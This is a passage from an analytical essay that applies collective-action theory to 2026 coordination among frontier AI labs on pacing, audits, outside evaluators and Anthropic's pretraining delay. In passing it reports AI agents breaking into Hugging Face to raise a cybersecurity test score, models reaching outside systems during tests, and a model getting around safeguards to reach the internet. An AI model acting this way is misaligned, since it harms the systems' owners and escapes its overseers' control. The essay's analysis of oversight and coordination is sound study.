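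Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reasons about a lab's share much as Olson did about a member's. A lab gets the benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In an illustrative calculation, three racing labs pass through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much each puts into research. Each lab races harder when there are more of them, even if their number does not itself add to the danger. If every lab published its findings about capabilities at once, they would slow to the coordinated pace, because publication would remove the rival part of the good, the chance to get ahead, and leave only the shared danger. This depends on every lab publishing immediately, and one that kept its findings secret could pull ahead.

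Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competing firms may deploy too early when being first is valuable, but may also wait to learn from rivals' experiments. This waiting resembles the volunteer's dilemma, with the information from the first deployment as the collective good.

There is a little experimental evidence on why people race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development. They were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it, and less likely when they were ahead. These findings were exploratory and came from pairs of individuals, so they don't directly show how the number of companies affects racing. They do suggest that a developer that is behind may be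 the hardest to bring into an agreement.

Most of these models concern caution or speed, where all the theories predict that extra competitors will cause problems. They are less informative about shared research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that labs collaborate on such research to avoid a race to the bottom. The theories imply that this should be easier than pacing, because a lab that doesn't take part cannot undo what the others discover.

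### Observations that would separate the theories

A failed pause would be weak evidence for any one theory. It would be more informative to compare research and pacing before and after a developer joins the leaders, as Meta did, or after two of them merge. If a capable newcomer joins, the theories predict:

| Theory | Total safety research | Research by each existing developer | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
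| Olson | Stays the same or falls | Falls | Harder |
| Rivalry critics | Rises | Falls | Harder |
| Oliver and Marwell | Rises if the newcomer is keen and rich | Need not fall | Harder if the newcomer will not slow down |

Researchers would have to allow for the companies' growth, since a company that doubles its staff may publish more for that reason alone. They would also have to judge the value of the work, because ten minor papers may matter less than one good method. One new company's entry could not settle the question, but it would count against Olson if total research then rose for reasons other than the existing companies' growth.

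The way an attempt at pacing fails would also help show which theory fits. If most developers agree and one demands special terms or races ahead, the problem is the holdout that Olson described. If all of them say they would follow but none starts, they lack the critical mass that Oliver and Marwell thought necessary. To tell these failures apart, observers need to know whether each developer slowed down, what it offered to do, and on what conditions.

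## What the leading AI developers did in 2026

In 2026 the leading AI developers agreed on audits within a few months but did not agree on pacing. Olson, his critics, and Oliver and Marwell would all have expected pacing to be harder to agree on than audits, so this outcome does not support one view over the others. Better evidence is who acted first, what they lost by doing so, and whether others followed.

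### The July statement

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two closest rivals, began the summer with different views about who should control the pace of AI development. In June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" development and promised to help build the means of doing so. OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, "not private companies acting alone".

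In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. He added that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

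Late that month, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask any company to slow down. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company.

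Signatories described the problem differently. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is close to Kim's position in the irrigation example. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge matters more in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma. Signing is easy, so the number of signatures does not show which description is right.

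Critics accused the signatories of virtue signalling, of naivety about China and of seeking rules that would favour their own companies. The AI Daily Brief said in *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) that these criticisms had merit, as did the complaint that the industry was asking Washington "to stop work it could theoretically stop itself". That last complaint is weaker than it sounds because a company, like Hardin's drivers, can consistently want a rule for everyone that it would not follow alone. But unlike a single driver, who has almost no effect on a city's smog, one of five leading developers might noticeably affect the frontier.

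The companies also had a commercial reason to want clearer rules. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models with little explanation. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. Even a company that cared only about profit might have preferred an agreed system for pacing, because it might have been more predictable.

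### What Anthropic would do alone

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, proposed three steps. In the first, each developer would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did, but wrote that the other two needed joint action.

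These steps differ in how much a company risks by acting alone, which explains much of this division. Evaluators may embarrass a company, but they need not slow it down, and they can find dangerous faults in its models even if no other company lets them in. A company that limits its progress loses its position if its rivals keep going. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

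Evaluators could also make a later agreement on pacing easier to verify. In Oliver and Marwell's terms, this would be an early contribution that raises the value of later ones.

Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the general direction. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but warned against concentrating AI power among a few. Olson's theory leaves out this drawback of small groups. Pacing might be easier with two developers than with five, but those two would have more power over everyone else.

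### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, so all five leading developers took part. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models are supposed to set up:

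- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, both during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

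The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though it leaves open turning the measures into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Basu, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

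Olson would have expected five companies to agree easily on audit standards, and they did, but the president brought them together and took credit for the result, much as a political entrepreneur would. The companies all signed on the same day, so adoption did not spread from a few early signatories to the rest, as Oliver and Marwell's theory suggests it would. That theory may still apply to the audits themselves, which require more of the companies than signing did.

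The signatories may also have been seeking freedom from regulation. If a voluntary accord makes Congress less likely to pass a strict law, every AI company benefits, including those that did not sign. Freedom from regulation is then an inclusive good of the kind that Olson's industry lobbies sought. A small industry's success in obtaining it is weak evidence that the same industry can supply safety to the public.

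Oliver and Marwell's theory better fits the series of incident reports that preceded the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which their models reached outside systems during tests, and Meta reported one of its own in August. By late September, Anthropic had reported four. Early reporters seem to have made it easier for others to come forward. However, a company whose model breaks into someone else's computers may expect the victim to reveal it, so some of these reports may have been less voluntary than they appear.

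### The antitrust dispute

Amodei had warned in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, and an agreement to hold back better models could look like a violation. A voluntary accord cannot suspend that law. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps to enforce it, expressed doubts about a request for an exemption. The administration also alleged "moat-digging", or using safety rules to keep competitors out, and consumers sued, alleging an illegal agreement.

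The dispute makes it harder to use pacing to test Olson's theory. If the leading developers cannot lawfully bargain over pace, they lose much of the advantage of being a small group. Their failure to agree could then be due to the law rather than to holdouts or the lack of a critical mass.

Legal risk also favours some kinds of cooperation over others. A company can postpone its own training or admit evaluators without asking its rivals, and audit standards restrict competition less than a shared limit on the speed of development does. The developers made most of their progress in these areas, which fear of lawsuits could explain, but each theory also predicts this pattern for reasons unrelated to antitrust law.

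### Outside evaluators

Anthropic acted on its commitment within about five weeks. *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organization works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Both companies accept outside scrutiny while keeping some control over what the public learns.

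This is the clearest case in the record of one leading developer making a sacrifice and another following. Amodei (2026) offered an explanation for such cases in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. By his account, once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He called this a "Race to the Top" and said that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

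If he is right, good safety practice gives a company a selective incentive, better recruits, and its rivals copy the practice to compete for the same people. In Oliver and Marwell's models, by contrast, early contributions encourage later ones by making them more productive. Competition for recruits also works without any agreement between companies, so it avoids the antitrust problem.

The main evidence for this mechanism is Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates mention a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could give rivals a false impression of its importance. He also objects that Anthropic's strategy draws other companies into the race to build superintelligence as well as the race to be responsible. Amodei concedes part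 of this, writing that the strategy works better for the leading company but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

OpenAI had other reasons to admit evaluators. It had signed the accord, which called for outside auditors, and its agents' attack on Hugging Face had damaged confidence in its controls. It might have reached the same agreements even if Anthropic had done nothing.

### The delay in pretraining

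On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

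Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to alignment and related projects. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

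*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's judgement that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Forecasters think the effect on dangerous capabilities will be much smaller. Estimates from Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, are medians and assume that the 14-day wait continues for as long as AI is taking over AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

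| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

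A waiting period has more effect than postponing a single training run because it applies to each new model. But researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, and Gould and Bostock point out that that model is only slightly behind the new one. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimated that even a 60-day wait would provide only about a third of a year. Lifland called the November essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the inadequacy of a 14-day wait "very nearly makes me speechless". Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from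 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50.

Amodei rejects the alternative these critics prefer, which is to stop or pause AI development. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him calling this "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

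The forecasts also affect how much Anthropic seems to be sacrificing by delaying. If the delay hardly postpones dangerous capabilities, Anthropic probably loses little of its technical lead. The commercial cost could be greater, since a model that starts training six weeks late may also go on sale late. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, less than two weeks after the company went public. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that shareholders expected a large sacrifice.

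### Whether rivals followed

No reports had appeared by early December of another leading developer postponing a training run to match Anthropic's postponement, but five days is too short to conclude that none will.

OpenAI had already slowed down twice, each time after an incident. The first was the pause in July. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained access to the internet. These pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes stop without waiting for the others, though OpenAI may have acted less for the public good than because it needed to fix a fault before carrying on.

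On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and loosening the limits as safety methods improve. They called refusing to build superintelligence if it meant giving up human control "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI had published its own scores the week before.

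Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and said that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

This is an offer to cooperate if others do, but it is not yet an all-or-none agreement, because there are no terms for anyone to accept. Nobody could act as a holdout of the kind Olson described either, because a company can demand an exemption from a limit only after somebody has proposed the limit.

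Chinese developers were outside all of these arrangements. None signed the accord, and none was reported to have slowed down in response to Anthropic's delay. Amodei estimated that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The gap may be smaller for models already available. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best public closed ones. Both gaps are longer than Anthropic's six-week delay, so Chinese competition did not make the delay pointless, but it would limit the value of a pause of a year or two.

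Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a few days after the accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had rejected closer cooperation. A hotline helps each country learn about accidents but gives neither a reason to slow down.

### Three explanations for Anthropic's conduct

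Anthropic may have acted because it had enough at stake to pay alone, because it hoped to start a critical mass, or because it expected to benefit from regulation and a good reputation. Most of what happened is consistent with at least two of these explanations:

| Event | Privileged member | Critical mass | Regulation and reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic committed to evaluators before its rivals did | Fits | Fits | Fits |
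| OpenAI admitted evaluators two months later | Not predicted | Fits | Fits, if OpenAI also wanted to restore trust |
| Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait but wants the law to require 60–90 days | Fits | Fits, if the short wait encourages others | Fits |
| No rival had matched the training delay by early December | Fits | Counts against it if it continues | Fits |
| Amodei opposed using a federal law to shield companies from state laws or lawsuits | No bearing | No bearing | Counts against it |

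With its 14-day wait, Anthropic resembles Olson's large member, who provides some of the good but less than the best amount. A law would make rivals wait too, removing most of the competitive disadvantage, so it makes sense for Anthropic to support a longer wait for everyone than it adopts alone. But a company that cared mainly about its reputation could also choose a small, visible measure and leave the more demanding one to Congress.

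The last row is the best evidence against the charge of seeking regulation to keep out competitors. A company that wanted rules for its own protection would probably ask for one federal law that replaced state laws and shielded compliant companies from lawsuits. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argued that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from liability. The evidence is not conclusive, because a large company can afford to comply with many state laws more easily than a new competitor can.

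Motives can also be mixed. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice. The theories do not require a single motive. Olson's condition for providing a collective good alone depends on a member's total gain, so a company that expects both a safer world and better recruits may adopt a measure that neither benefit would justify by itself.
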